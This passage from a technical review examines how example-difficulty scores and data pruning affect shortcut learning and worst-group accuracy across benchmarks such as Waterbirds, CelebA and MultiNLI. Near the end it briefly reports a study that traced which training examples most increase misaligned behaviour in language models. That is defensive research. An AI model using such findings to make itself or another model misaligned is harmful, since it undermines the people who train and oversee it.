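The five scores were EL2N, prediction entropy, the forgetting count, the distance to the nearest cluster centre and the distance to the class centre. For the first three, Dharmasiri and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on each dataset. They trained for 20 epochs on images or 5 on text to compute EL2N and entropy, and for 200 epochs on images or 20 on text to count forgetting. They computed the two distances using the pretrained network without fine-tuning.

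They then chose a coreset by one of five policies: taking the hardest examples, the easiest, those closest to the median score, a stratified sample from 50 score bins, or a random sample. A sixth policy used the true group labels to make the groups as equal in size as possible, to indicate what better selection could achieve.

Each policy selected examples separately within each class, so a subset had equally many examples of each class unless one ran out. Without this step, difficulty scores can badly distort class sizes. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, cut CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to a tenth of its size using a score based on how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. Some classes disappeared entirely, even though this score arguably gave the best average accuracy of those they compared.

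Finally, Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a new network on each subset by ERM, using the same number of training steps for every subset. A network trained on 2% of Waterbirds therefore went through its roughly 96 images about 5,000 times.

### Bias level

A dataset's bias level is the largest value of the ratio P(a | y) / P(a) over all pairs of a class y and a shortcut feature a. The same ratio separates bias-aligned from bias-conflicting groups.

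In UrbanCars-C, for example, a version of UrbanCars in which the object beside the car is the only shortcut, each class has 4,000 cars. 95% of them have the usual object, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.90. It would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 if the objects had nothing to do with the car type, and 1 / 0.5 = 2 if every car had its usual object.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut feature | Bias level |
|---|---|---|---|
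| Nico-spurious | Six classes of photographs | Context, such as grass, rock or dim light | 11.06 |
| Colored MNIST | Ten digits | Colour | 10.38 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background | 3.67 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 2.28 |
| UrbanCars-A | Urban or country car | Background and object | 1.99 |
| UrbanCars-B | Urban or country car | Background | 1.90 |
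| UrbanCars-C | Urban or country car | Object | 1.90 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1.62 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 1.45 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 1.41 |

The bias level depends on the class sizes as well as on the shortcut. Waterbirds has a level of 3.67 only because waterbirds are rare. In a random subset with equal classes, the level drops to about 1.9, although 95% of the birds are still on their usual background. A subset should therefore be compared with a random one of the same size, not with the full dataset. The measure also ignores the direction of the association, so a set with only the bias-conflicting cars would have a bias level of 2, the same as a set with none.

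### Average precision

To test the scores as detectors, Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked all the examples from hardest to easiest and computed average precision, which needs no cut-off between hard and easy. It is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall if one flags everything down to position n. Recall rises only when the next example is bias-conflicting, so AP is simply the precision at each bias-conflicting example, averaged over all of them.

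Suppose a ranking of four images runs conflicting, aligned, conflicting, aligned. Precision is 1/1 at the first conflicting image and 2/3 at the second, so average precision (AP), the mean of the two, is 0.83. (The scikit-learn documentation for *average_precision_score* uses an example with the same order.) A perfect ranking has an AP of 1, and a random one has an AP close to the share of bias-conflicting examples in the data.

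### The scores as detectors

EL2N and entropy did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison (Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, UrbanCars-C, MetaShift and CivilComments). Entropy's result is a little surprising, since entropy is low when a shortcut makes a network confidently wrong. Perhaps 20 epochs were enough for the networks to start learning the exceptions and become uncertain about them.

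Forgetting counts gave mixed results. Their AP was 23.9% on Waterbirds (chance was 4.7%) and 13.8% on UrbanCars-C (chance was 5.0%), but on MetaShift it was 35.9%, only slightly above chance (30.4%). Even on Waterbirds, they were a weak detector of bias-conflicting images, since on average about three quarters of the images ranked at or above each one were bias-aligned.

The embedding distances gave a clear signal on Colored MNIST and a weaker one on Waterbirds, but Dharmasiri and colleagues describe them as close to random on the more realistic datasets. The distance to the class centre had an AP of 5.2% on UrbanCars-C (chance 5.0%), 35.0% on MetaShift (chance 30.4%) and 37.3% on CivilComments (chance 38.2%). Fine-tuning the embeddings on each dataset changed these figures to 6.8%, 34.5% and 45.8%.

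The two kinds of score perform more similarly than this summary suggests. On MetaShift, the class-centre distance scored less than a point below the forgetting count, and on CivilComments fine-tuning raised its score to more than 7 points above chance. Dharmasiri and colleagues also report that the two kinds were about equally informative on UrbanCars-A, CelebA and MultiNLI.

CivilComments is a poor test of detection for the same reason as CelebA, which has many non-blond women. The group counts and bias level imply that nearly nine in ten bias-conflicting comments in CivilComments are non-toxic and mention a demographic group. Most comments that mention a group are non-toxic, so these are unlikely to be hard for a network to learn.

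### Bias in the selected subsets

Dharmasiri and colleagues compared subsets containing 10% of UrbanCars-C. The bias level was 1.54 for the hardest examples by EL2N, 1.92 for a random sample and 2.0 for the easiest examples. With 400 images per class in the subset, a level of 1.54 means that 23% to 32% of the images were bias-conflicting, depending on how evenly the bias-conflicting images were split between the classes, compared with 5% in the full dataset. The hardest 10% therefore contained roughly half to two thirds of all the bias-conflicting images, but at least two thirds of the images in that subset were bias-aligned. This supports claim (a) and contradicts claim (b).

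A level of 2.0 is the maximum for two equal classes. Among the easiest tenth, at least one class had almost no bias-conflicting images left. Anyone who keeps only easy examples to save on training costs can therefore lose a whole group without noticing.

Selecting examples by distance to the nearest cluster centre hardly changed the bias level of UrbanCars-C, which was 1.92 to 1.93 under every policy. On Waterbirds the level ranged from 1.89 to 2.00, against 1.87 for a random subset. Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are less likely to make the bias worse by accident. This holds for UrbanCars-C, but a level of 2.00 on Waterbirds again means that one class had lost nearly all its bias-conflicting images.

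### Worst-group accuracy after training

Training the next network on a less biased subset should make it more robust, and with 40% subsets it often did. The table shows worst-group accuracy for subsets chosen by EL2N, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.0 (99.8) | 87.2 (99.9) | 0.0 (98.4) |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 30.2 (95.2) |
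| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 (90.2) | 52.0 (90.1) | 15.6 (91.8) |
| UrbanCars-A | 16.8 (96.4) | 23.2 (97.2) | 7.2 (94.4) |
| MetaShift | 73.8 (88.3) | 78.5 (90.6) | 58.6 (86.4) |
| UrbanCars-C | 52.0 (86.8) | 54.0 (89.2) | 49.6 (63.7) |
| Nico-spurious | 44.0 (93.9) | 44.0 (95.8) | 32.0 (93.7) |
| CivilComments | 77.4 (88.8) | 63.0 (84.3) | 43.2 (68.1) |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 (78.8) | 46.0 (61.5) | 46.0 (78.1) |
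| CelebA | 58.9 (93.4) | 38.3 (94.9) | 79.0 (88.0) |

The hardest examples did better than a random sample on six datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. The six include Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the two datasets with the most obviously simple shortcuts.

Dharmasiri and colleagues treat a model as having collapsed if its average accuracy is at least 10 points below that of a model trained on the random subset. A collapsed model's low worst-group accuracy may only mean that it does badly overall. By this rule, models collapsed when trained on the hard subset of MultiNLI, the easy subsets of CivilComments and UrbanCars-C, and the median subset of UrbanCars-C. Models trained on the hard subsets of CelebA and CivilComments did not collapse. On CelebA, average accuracy was even higher than with random selection, so someone without group labels would not notice the 20-point loss on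 the worst group.

### Why hard selection backfires on CelebA

A 40% subset with equal classes would need about 32,500 blond faces, but CelebA has only about 24,000, so every 40% subset contains all of them, including all 1,387 blond men. The policies can differ only in which 41,000 or so non-blond faces they add, so the reversal can't be due to hard selection missing the blond men.

An analysis by Vysogorets and colleagues suggests what went wrong. It considers two classes of equal size, each normally distributed along a line. The easier class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the harder one has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classification threshold with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the easier class and 12.1% of the harder one. Moving the threshold to −1/3 makes both error rates 9.1%, the lowest possible rate for whichever class does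 worse.

Randomly discarding examples until the easier class is half the size of the other makes ordinary training settle on that threshold. Pruning by difficulty, which here removes the examples nearest to their class centres, also takes more from the easier class. But the threshold barely moves, because this pruning keeps the examples near it, which determine its position. Random pruning to the same class sizes shifts the threshold because it also removes examples of the easier class near it.

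In CelebA, the hard non-blond faces are probably those with light or ambiguous hair, close to the boundary with blond. Keeping them would preserve the boundary that a network learns from the full, unequal classes. The figures fit this well. Keeping the hard 40% gave nearly the same worst-group and average accuracy as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network trained on all of CelebA (41.1% and 94.8%). Keeping only the easy non-blond faces would shift the boundary so that the network calls more faces blond. This would help blond men but lower accuracy on the far more numerous non-blond faces, as the fall in average accuracy to 88.0% suggests. If so, the CelebA result has more to do with class sizes than with gender.

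Vysogorets and colleagues found the same pattern in real image datasets. Pruning by difficulty rarely improved accuracy on the worst class, but random selection often did when it used the class proportions from the difficulty scores. (They also cite a 2023 study by Pote and colleagues, in which EL2N pruning helped the weaker classes when it kept 80–90% of the data.) Liu and colleagues similarly found that replacing the images in their Waterbirds error set with random ones from the same groups lowered accuracy by less than a point. In both cases, hardness was more useful for setting proportions than for choosing individual examples.

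### Other subset sizes

The success at 40% did not carry over to every other size. The counts below cover the ten datasets at each size for which Dharmasiri and colleagues published figures.

| Subset size | Hardest better than random | Equal | Hardest worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three of the ten datasets are versions of UrbanCars, and they supply three of the five successes at 60%.

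Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that hard selection makes models more robust once the subset is large enough. They put the required size at roughly 10% for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and above 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. At 60%, however, hard selection still trailed random selection on both MetaShift (70.8% against 75.4%) and CivilComments (55.4% against 72.4%). On Colored MNIST, it led by 25 points at 40% but trailed by 16 at 60%. Hard selection failed most consistently on CelebA and CivilComments, where it trailed at all four subset sizes.

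Some of this is noise. The accuracy tables have no error bars, and on CelebA, random subsets of 5%, 10%, 40% and 60% reached 47.2%, 75.6%, 58.9% and 73.3%. The 17-point drop between 10% and 40% has no obvious cause, so single differences of that size are not very reliable. Every worst-group figure for Nico-spurious is a multiple of 2, which suggests a test group of about 50 images, so one image changes accuracy by 2 points.

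Fazla and Hashemi repeated part of the experiment on four datasets and averaged each result over three runs. They weighted the loss to correct for class sizes.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Random 40% | Hardest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 85.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 1.8 | 52.7 | 28.7 | 52.2 |
| MetaShift | 66.0 | 35.2 | 71.3 | 75.5 |
| UrbanCars-B | 51.1 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 73.3 |

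These results confirm that the hardest 40% can train a more robust model than a random 40%. On Waterbirds, however, the hardest 60% did slightly worse than a random 60%. Fazla and Hashemi did not include CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI, the three datasets on which the hardest 40% had done worse than a random 40%, so their results don't weaken those counterexamples.

The two studies had opposite results on UrbanCars-B at 10%. Hard selection did 23 points worse in Fazla and Hashemi's runs but 12 points better (44.4% against 32.4%) in Dharmasiri and colleagues' runs. The size at which hard selection starts to help therefore seems to depend on both the training procedure and the dataset.

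### When the group shares are equal

Very small subsets of hard examples had the lowest bias levels of all the policies but produced some of the least robust models. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the true group labels to fix the number of examples from each group, then filled each group's quota with its hardest, its easiest or randomly chosen examples. The bias levels were identical, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the difficulty of the examples within the groups.

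On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, models trained on the hardest examples of each group had worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than that of models trained on random examples. Training on each group's easiest examples also worked better than training on its hardest. So if hard examples help at all, it is because more of them are bias-conflicting. Once the group shares are fixed, choosing harder examples does not help and can lower worst-group accuracy.

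Subsets chosen by distance to cluster centres gave a similar result. With 10% of UrbanCars-C, the bias level (the strength of the shortcut) was nearly the same under all the policies, but worst-group accuracy was 27.6% for the most atypical images, those farthest from the centres, and 48.8% for both the random and the median subsets.

Even when a method such as Just Train Twice correctly selects an image of a landbird on water, it tends to pick one in which the bird is also hard to recognise, which may make the image a poor one to learn from.

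Fazla and Hashemi designed their selection method with this problem in mind. They first train a biased network for a tenth of the usual time, giving extra weight to the examples it already fits well. They then train a second network with the biased network's log-probabilities added to its output, similar to Sanh and colleagues' product of experts, so training favors features that the biased network missed. They use each example's average loss under the first network to measure how hard its shortcut is to learn, and its average loss under the second to measure how hard its core feature is to learn.

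The method clusters the examples by their loss under the biased network and draws at random from the high-loss cluster. If that does not fill the subset, it adds examples from the other cluster based on their core difficulty. It adds the easiest ones for large subsets and, on most datasets, a range of difficulties for small ones. With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on Colored MNIST, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. Except on Waterbirds, these accuracies were well above those from training on the hardest 10% by EL2N.

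That comparison changes both how bias-conflicting examples are detected and which of the other examples are chosen. To test the choice alone, Fazla and Hashemi used the true labels to include all the bias-conflicting examples, then added bias-aligned ones either by core difficulty or at random. Selecting by core difficulty raised worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 88.3% on Colored MNIST, where the method takes the easiest digits, and from 80.8% to 85.4% on MetaShift. On the other two datasets, it changed accuracy by about a point or less. The random result on Colored MNIST varied by about 14 points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

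### Very small subsets and the hardest 3%

When the subsets were smallest, training on the hardest examples could make networks less accurate than random guessing. Networks trained on the hardest 10% had an average accuracy of 10.0% on CivilComments, 42.9% on MetaShift and 19.5% on MultiNLI. Random guessing would give 50% on the first two and 33% on MultiNLI.

Dharmasiri and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work, that the hardest examples cover too little of the data or that the network overfits to their peculiarities. Either could reduce accuracy to chance, but neither easily explains results so far below it, because a network that is wrong nine times out of ten has learned something systematic. The hardest examples of a class may look like typical members of another class or have the wrong label, and a network trained only on them would learn to give the opposite answer.

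A simple remedy is to discard the hardest 3% and select the next hardest instead. Compared with selecting the hardest examples, this raised worst-group accuracy at subset sizes of 2% and 5% on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, and at 2%, 5% and 10% on MetaShift, even though it made the subsets more biased. If the 3% refers to the whole dataset, a 2% subset would share no examples with the original selection, and a 5% subset would share only two fifths.

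Median and stratified selection also avoid the most extreme examples. On MetaShift at 5%, worst-group accuracy was 6.2% for the hardest examples, 21.2% for a stratified sample and 56.9% for examples near the median. But a random sample reached 55.4%, so median selection mostly just undid the harm done by selecting the hardest examples. On Waterbirds at 10%, where selecting the hardest examples worked (68.5%), median selection lowered the result to 47.2%. Dharmasiri and colleagues therefore don't recommend any of these remedies for general use.

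The usual advice for very small subsets is to choose the easiest examples, because this protects average accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues warn that this can hide poor results for small groups. Training on the easiest 5% of Waterbirds gave 94.8% average accuracy and 24.8% worst-group accuracy, while a random 5% gave 95.3% and 44.7%. A subset of the same size, balanced using group labels, reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy.

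### The recommended rule

For datasets without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend choosing the hardest examples and making the subset large enough that a model trained on it performs at least about as well as one trained on a random subset of the same size. Without the labels, this comparison has to rely on average accuracy.

The paper's own figures can be used to check the rule. At 40%, hard selection roughly matched or exceeded random selection in average accuracy on eight datasets. Worst-group accuracy was higher on six of these, equal on Nico-spurious and lower on CelebA. Both measures fell on CivilComments and MultiNLI, where the rule correctly excludes hard selection.

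At 60%, the rule was no better than chance at predicting whether hard selection would raise worst-group accuracy. Nine datasets passed the comparison, but worst-group accuracy rose on only four and fell on the other five. On MultiNLI, the only dataset that failed, hard selection raised worst-group accuracy from 58.0% to 65.3%. Average accuracy can rule out a collapsed model, but it can't show whether the hard examples have reduced the model's dependence on a shortcut.

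Dharmasiri and colleagues caution that their datasets don't represent every kind of spurious correlation. All ten have shortcuts that somebody had already identified and labelled, and in several, the dataset makers deliberately added the shortcut.

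## Hard examples that contain the shortcut

In most of the datasets discussed so far, nearly every training example contains a strong shortcut feature, and the few examples where relying on it gives the wrong answer tend to be hard. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied weaker and rarer shortcuts. They found that a network learns to rely on a shortcut mainly from examples that contain it and whose core feature is hard to learn. They therefore recommend removing hard examples, which Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping.

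### A line through 100 images

Mulchandani and Kim first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used the EL2N formula to score each image's difficulty after 10 of the 160 epochs. These photographs contain no significant shortcut, so Mulchandani and Kim treated the score as a measure of how hard each image's core feature is to learn.

They then chose 100 images from one class, which were 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and drew a vertical line through the middle of each. They trained a new network on this modified dataset, which they call CIFAR-10S. To see whether the network relied on the line, they added it to all the test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

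When the line was on the 100 easiest images, there were almost no such errors by the end of training, even with the largest of three lines. When it was on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified almost all the test images of the second class. Even the smallest line caused many more errors when it was on the hardest images than when it was on the easiest. As the line moved to progressively harder sets of 100 images, the errors increased faster than the difficulty.

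The network relied on the line early in training in both cases. When the line was on easy images, the errors were frequent in the first half of training and rare in the second, but when it was on hard images, they stayed level or increased.

A text version of the experiment gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim removed every example with a negation word from MultiNLI, which left 191,504 training examples, and scored the difficulty of the rest. They then added "never" to the end of 100 examples labelled as contradictions. The table shows accuracy on test examples that also end in "never" but belong to the other two classes, using whichever class had the lower accuracy.

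| Where "never" appears in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to the shortcut. The text results don't quite support this, since adding the word to the easiest examples still lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with 66 points for the hardest.

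### Why a hard core feature makes the difference

Training changes a network only where doing so lowers the loss. Learning to use the line lowers the loss very little when the network can already classify an image by the object in it, but it may be the easiest way to lower the loss when the object is hard to recognise.

Suppose there are only two classes and the network has learned what it can from the objects. Its margin might be 4 on an easy image and −1 on a hard one, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 and 0.27 respectively. Each image's gradient on the weights for the line is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.02 for the easy image and 0.73 for the hard one, so the hard image's gradient is about 40 times as large. If the line adds 3 to the margin, the loss falls from 0.018 to 0.001 on the easy image and from 1.31 to 0.13 on the hard one.

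This also explains why the network relied on the line early in training in both cases. It recognises few objects then, so even the easy images strongly push it to use the line. As it learns the objects, that push weakens, and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) can then probably undo most of what the network learned about the line.

No training image outside the first class had a line, so the training set contained no counterexamples to the line shortcut. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the 240 bias-conflicting images are counterexamples to the background shortcut.

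Murali and colleagues compared the average difficulty of a shortcut with that of the core feature. The line experiment shows that this average is not enough to tell whether a shortcut is harmful, because the result depended on which images had the line, even though the classes and the line were the same each time.

### Shortcuts learned from a handful of examples

A network can also learn a shortcut from far fewer than 100 images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few randomly chosen training images of one class. They used CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images, each with at least 50,000 training examples. They then counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image,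 altering only one to three training images increased this count significantly.

They also tested natural shortcuts with NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and context. They removed every training image with a particular context, such as autumn, and put back a few from a single class. Putting back ten images significantly increased wrong predictions of that class in five of nine trials.

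Differences in method may explain why three images had an effect here when 100 easy ones had almost none in the line experiment. Yang and colleagues counted modest changes in probability, while Mulchandani and Kim counted only images that the network misclassified. Yang and colleagues also chose their images at random, so some probably had hard core features.

Such shortcuts are difficult to notice. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed in any of these experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3%. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further once the training set contained about 10 to 100 altered images.

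Yang and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a linear model in which a share γ of the training examples contains the shortcut. The model's reliance on the shortcut jumps as soon as γ rises above zero if the shortcut is strong compared with the random variation in the same part of the input. When that part of the input is otherwise almost constant, the model can give it a large weight without affecting its predictions on examples without the shortcut.

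The model also suggests two remedies, adding noise to the inputs and penalising large weights. Both reduced the effect in real networks, but neither eliminated it. Yang and colleagues also tried two methods for deleting the influence of the altered images, but neither was effective. One of them used influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples.

### Where examples with the shortcut fall on the difficulty scale

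In the line experiment, Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty before adding the shortcut. Usually, though, researchers can only score data that already contains the shortcut, and the shortcut may make an image whose core feature is hard to learn look easy.

Mulchandani and Kim added lines to random images of one class, then scored the difficulty of every image in the altered dataset. When the line was a much stronger signal than the core feature, almost all the images with a line were in the easier half. When it was only slightly stronger, they were spread evenly over the whole range of difficulty. Both lines caused errors on the second class's test images, 58.0% of them with the stronger line and 13.76% with the weaker one.

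The same contrast appears in other datasets. In Waterbirds, images with the usual background make up most of the easier half. In MultiNLI, almost half of the examples with the shortcut are in the easiest quarter and 15% are in the hardest quarter. If difficulty and the shortcut were unrelated, each quarter would contain 25% of them.

Mulchandani and Kim's example of a weak shortcut comes from CelebA. The task is to tell men from women, and in the training set only 10% of the men's images and none of the women's include eyeglasses. That was enough to make the network much less accurate on women with glasses. Yet when they ranked the training images by difficulty, those with glasses were spread evenly across the ranking.

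Hardness therefore carried almost no information about which images contained the shortcut, although the shortcut did considerable harm. Claims (b) and (d), that hard examples are probably not bias-aligned and that sorting by hardness sorts by spuriosity, both fail here. The detector used in *Just Train Twice* would not have helped either. With strong regularization and one or two epochs of training, the network's accuracy did not separate the images with glasses from those without, even when half of the men wore them, although the same approach did separate the groups in the hair-colour task.

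### Removing the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim then tested whether removing hard examples weakens the shortcut. In the first test, they used their knowledge of which men wore glasses to remove images only from that group. Removing the hardest 10% greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% did not improve it at all, so the hardest 3% must have been enough for the model to learn the shortcut.

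It is unclear how many images this involved. According to the main text, 10% of the men wore glasses, but the appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 without. The paper also reports that the hardest 10% of the images with glasses make up 1% of the training set, which fits neither description.

The second test did not use labels for the glasses. If the shortcut is spread evenly across difficulty levels, the hardest images in each class should include those that contain the shortcut and whose core feature is hard to learn. Removing a small share of the hardest images from both classes did improve accuracy on women with glasses.

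The same method worked on part of Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes with strong shortcuts. Pictures of skis and dog sleds both tend to show snow, people, trees and hills. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on 100 ordinary ski pictures and 59 dog-sled pictures with as little of this scenery as possible. The network misclassified many dog sleds as skis, but fewer when trained without the hardest images.

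The procedure for Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where the shortcut is strong, is different and requires group labels. It removes the hardest examples only from groups in which the shortcut agrees with the label. On Waterbirds, it also makes the two classes equal in size. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
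| ERM | None | 74.81 (98.10) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 (93.3) | 72.6 (78.6) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.0 (93.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Removing the hardest | Training and validation | 90.93 (92.48) | 75.88 (81.07) |

These are good results, but the group DRO figure on Waterbirds is lower than the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues reported. The Waterbirds gain could also come from the change in group proportions. Removing half of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and then reducing the landbirds to the number of remaining waterbirds raises the share of bias-conflicting images in the training set from 5% to about 21%. Removing random images from the same groups would change the proportions in the same way, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

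The evidence from MultiNLI and the eyeglasses task is stronger because there Mulchandani and Kim also tested removing equal numbers of easy examples from the groups with the shortcut. This changed the group sizes in the same way but did not improve worst-group accuracy.

Fazla and Hashemi provide some independent evidence. For larger subsets, their selection method leaves out images that have an easy shortcut and a hard core feature. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy after training on 60% of the data with that of a baseline, which uses the true labels to include every bias-conflicting image and adds random bias-aligned ones.

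| Dataset | All bias-conflicting images, random others | Fazla and Hashemi's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| MetaShift | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 72.8 | 80.4 |

The baseline already contained every bias-conflicting image, so the gains on the last three datasets probably come from the choice of bias-aligned images. A likely reason is that the method leaves out images whose core features are hard to learn, although it also favours images whose shortcut is hard to learn. The method brought no gain on Waterbirds, which suggests that Mulchandani and Kim's improvement there may come more from the group proportions than from the difficulty of the removed images.

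### Core difficulty and example difficulty

Mulchandani and Kim's central finding is about the difficulty of the core feature, but a standard score measures the difficulty of the whole example. They know the core difficulty in the line and "never" experiments because they scored the data before adding the shortcut. They also argue that the two kinds of difficulty are similar within a group of examples that share a shortcut. For instance, the negation words in MultiNLI come from a short list, so differences in difficulty must come mostly from the rest of the text.

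This argument works less well when the shortcut varies between examples. A landbird on land may be hard to classify because the bird is half hidden or because little of the land is visible. Removing the hardest images from this group would therefore also discard those with the weakest shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi found that EL2N scores for individual Waterbirds images changed considerably when they removed the backgrounds, so the score doesn't depend only on the bird.

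When images from different groups are compared, a strong shortcut makes loss an even worse guide to how hard the bird is to see. Removing the images with the highest loss could then discard clearly visible landbirds on water, where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, and keep half-hidden landbirds on land.

### When to keep hard examples and when to drop them

The right choice depends on how strong the shortcut is and whether the training set contains bias-conflicting examples. If the shortcut is strong but has some exceptions, examples are hard partly because they conflict with it. The hard examples then include many of the exceptions, so dropping them makes the bias worse. Fazla and Hashemi measured how much worse by training on 80% of each dataset, after removing either random examples or the hardest by EL2N, and comparing worst-group accuracy.

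| Dataset | Random 20% removed | Hardest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 28.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 66.0 |
| UrbanCars-B | 61.9 | 32.7 |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%.

If the shortcut is weak, hard examples are as likely as any others to contain it, and the model learns it most effectively from the hard examples that do. Dropping hard examples can then help. In the eyeglasses task, dropping them also did little harm, because the training set contained no women with glasses who could be removed.

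Even when a shortcut is strong, most hard examples can contain it, because exceptions are so rare. Keeping the hardest quarter of Waterbirds would mean keeping at least 950 images with the usual background, and those whose core features are hard to learn encourage a model to rely on the background. This may help explain why choosing the hardest examples within each group did not improve robustness in Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments.

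With group labels, one can keep all the bias-conflicting examples and drop only the hardest bias-aligned ones. If the labels are missing, one has to know how strong the shortcut is before choosing which examples to drop, and one can't tell this from difficulty scores alone. The only evidence for dropping hard examples without group labels comes from the eyeglasses task and the ski and dog-sled pictures, both of which Mulchandani and Kim set up themselves.

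### Tracing bias to particular training examples

Hardness is only an indirect guide to which examples teach a shortcut. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) estimates each training example's effect on the worst-performing groups and removes the harmful examples. The method doesn't use hardness and needs group labels only for a validation set.

It starts from a datamodel, a simple function that predicts how well a network would classify a given validation image from the list of examples in its training set. Each training example i has a coefficient τᵢ for that image, and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients of the examples included. Jain and colleagues estimate the coefficients from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. They then average them over the validation images in each group g and combine the groups into one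 score per training example:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

Both sums are over the groups, and ℓ_g is an ordinary network's loss on group g, so groups with a higher loss get more weight. Suppose two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.1, which gives them weights of 0.87 and 0.13. An example with a coefficient of −0.1 for the first group and +0.3 for the second scores −0.087 + 0.039 = −0.048. D3M removes every example with a negative score, so it would remove this one even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

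The results below are worst-group accuracies. In CelebA-Age, the network classifies faces as young or old, and gender is the shortcut.

| Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M with inferred groups | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

In principle, the version with inferred groups needs no group labels. It splits each class's validation images by the main direction in which their coefficients vary. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues looked through these directions and picked the one that captured negation.

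CelebA-Age has about 40,000 faces that fit the link between age and gender and 10,000 that don't. Balancing the two sets would require removing 30,000 faces, but D3M reached higher accuracy by removing about 10,000. As in the eyeglasses task, an example can contain the shortcut without contributing much to the bias.

The most harmful faces included young people with gray hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or stubble. Many of the harmful faces that Jain and colleagues inspected had wrong labels, which fits Mulchandani and Kim's explanation. If a picture of an old woman is labeled "young", the core feature, age, contradicts the label, and the network has to fit the label in some other way. It can easily use gender, because young women are over-represented in the training set and the shortcut therefore agrees with the wrong label. But Jain and colleagues didn't measure core difficulty,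 so their results don't show how many of the harmful examples a difficulty score would have found.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use influence estimates to reweight training examples instead of deleting them. They estimate each example's influence on a small set with group labels, update the weights and repeat. They retrain only the network's last layer, because the influence formula is exact there. Their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

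Adding up separate influence estimates for each example ignores how the examples interact. The most influential ones tend to be similar, so selecting them all gives a redundant set. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples and predicts the effect of whole groups considerably better. D3M also adds up individual coefficients, so it could have the same problem. If a model learns the same shortcut from a hundred images, removing any one of them may change very little.

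Knowing which examples are harmful also doesn't explain why they are. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence estimates to find the training examples that most increase misaligned behaviour in language models. Training on examples with higher estimated influence raised the rate of misalignment, and training on those with lower estimated influence reduced it. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive an example was, but selecting examples by those two qualities worked less well than selecting by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list of harmful examples found with one model may not apply to another.

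## Examples that are hard for other reasons

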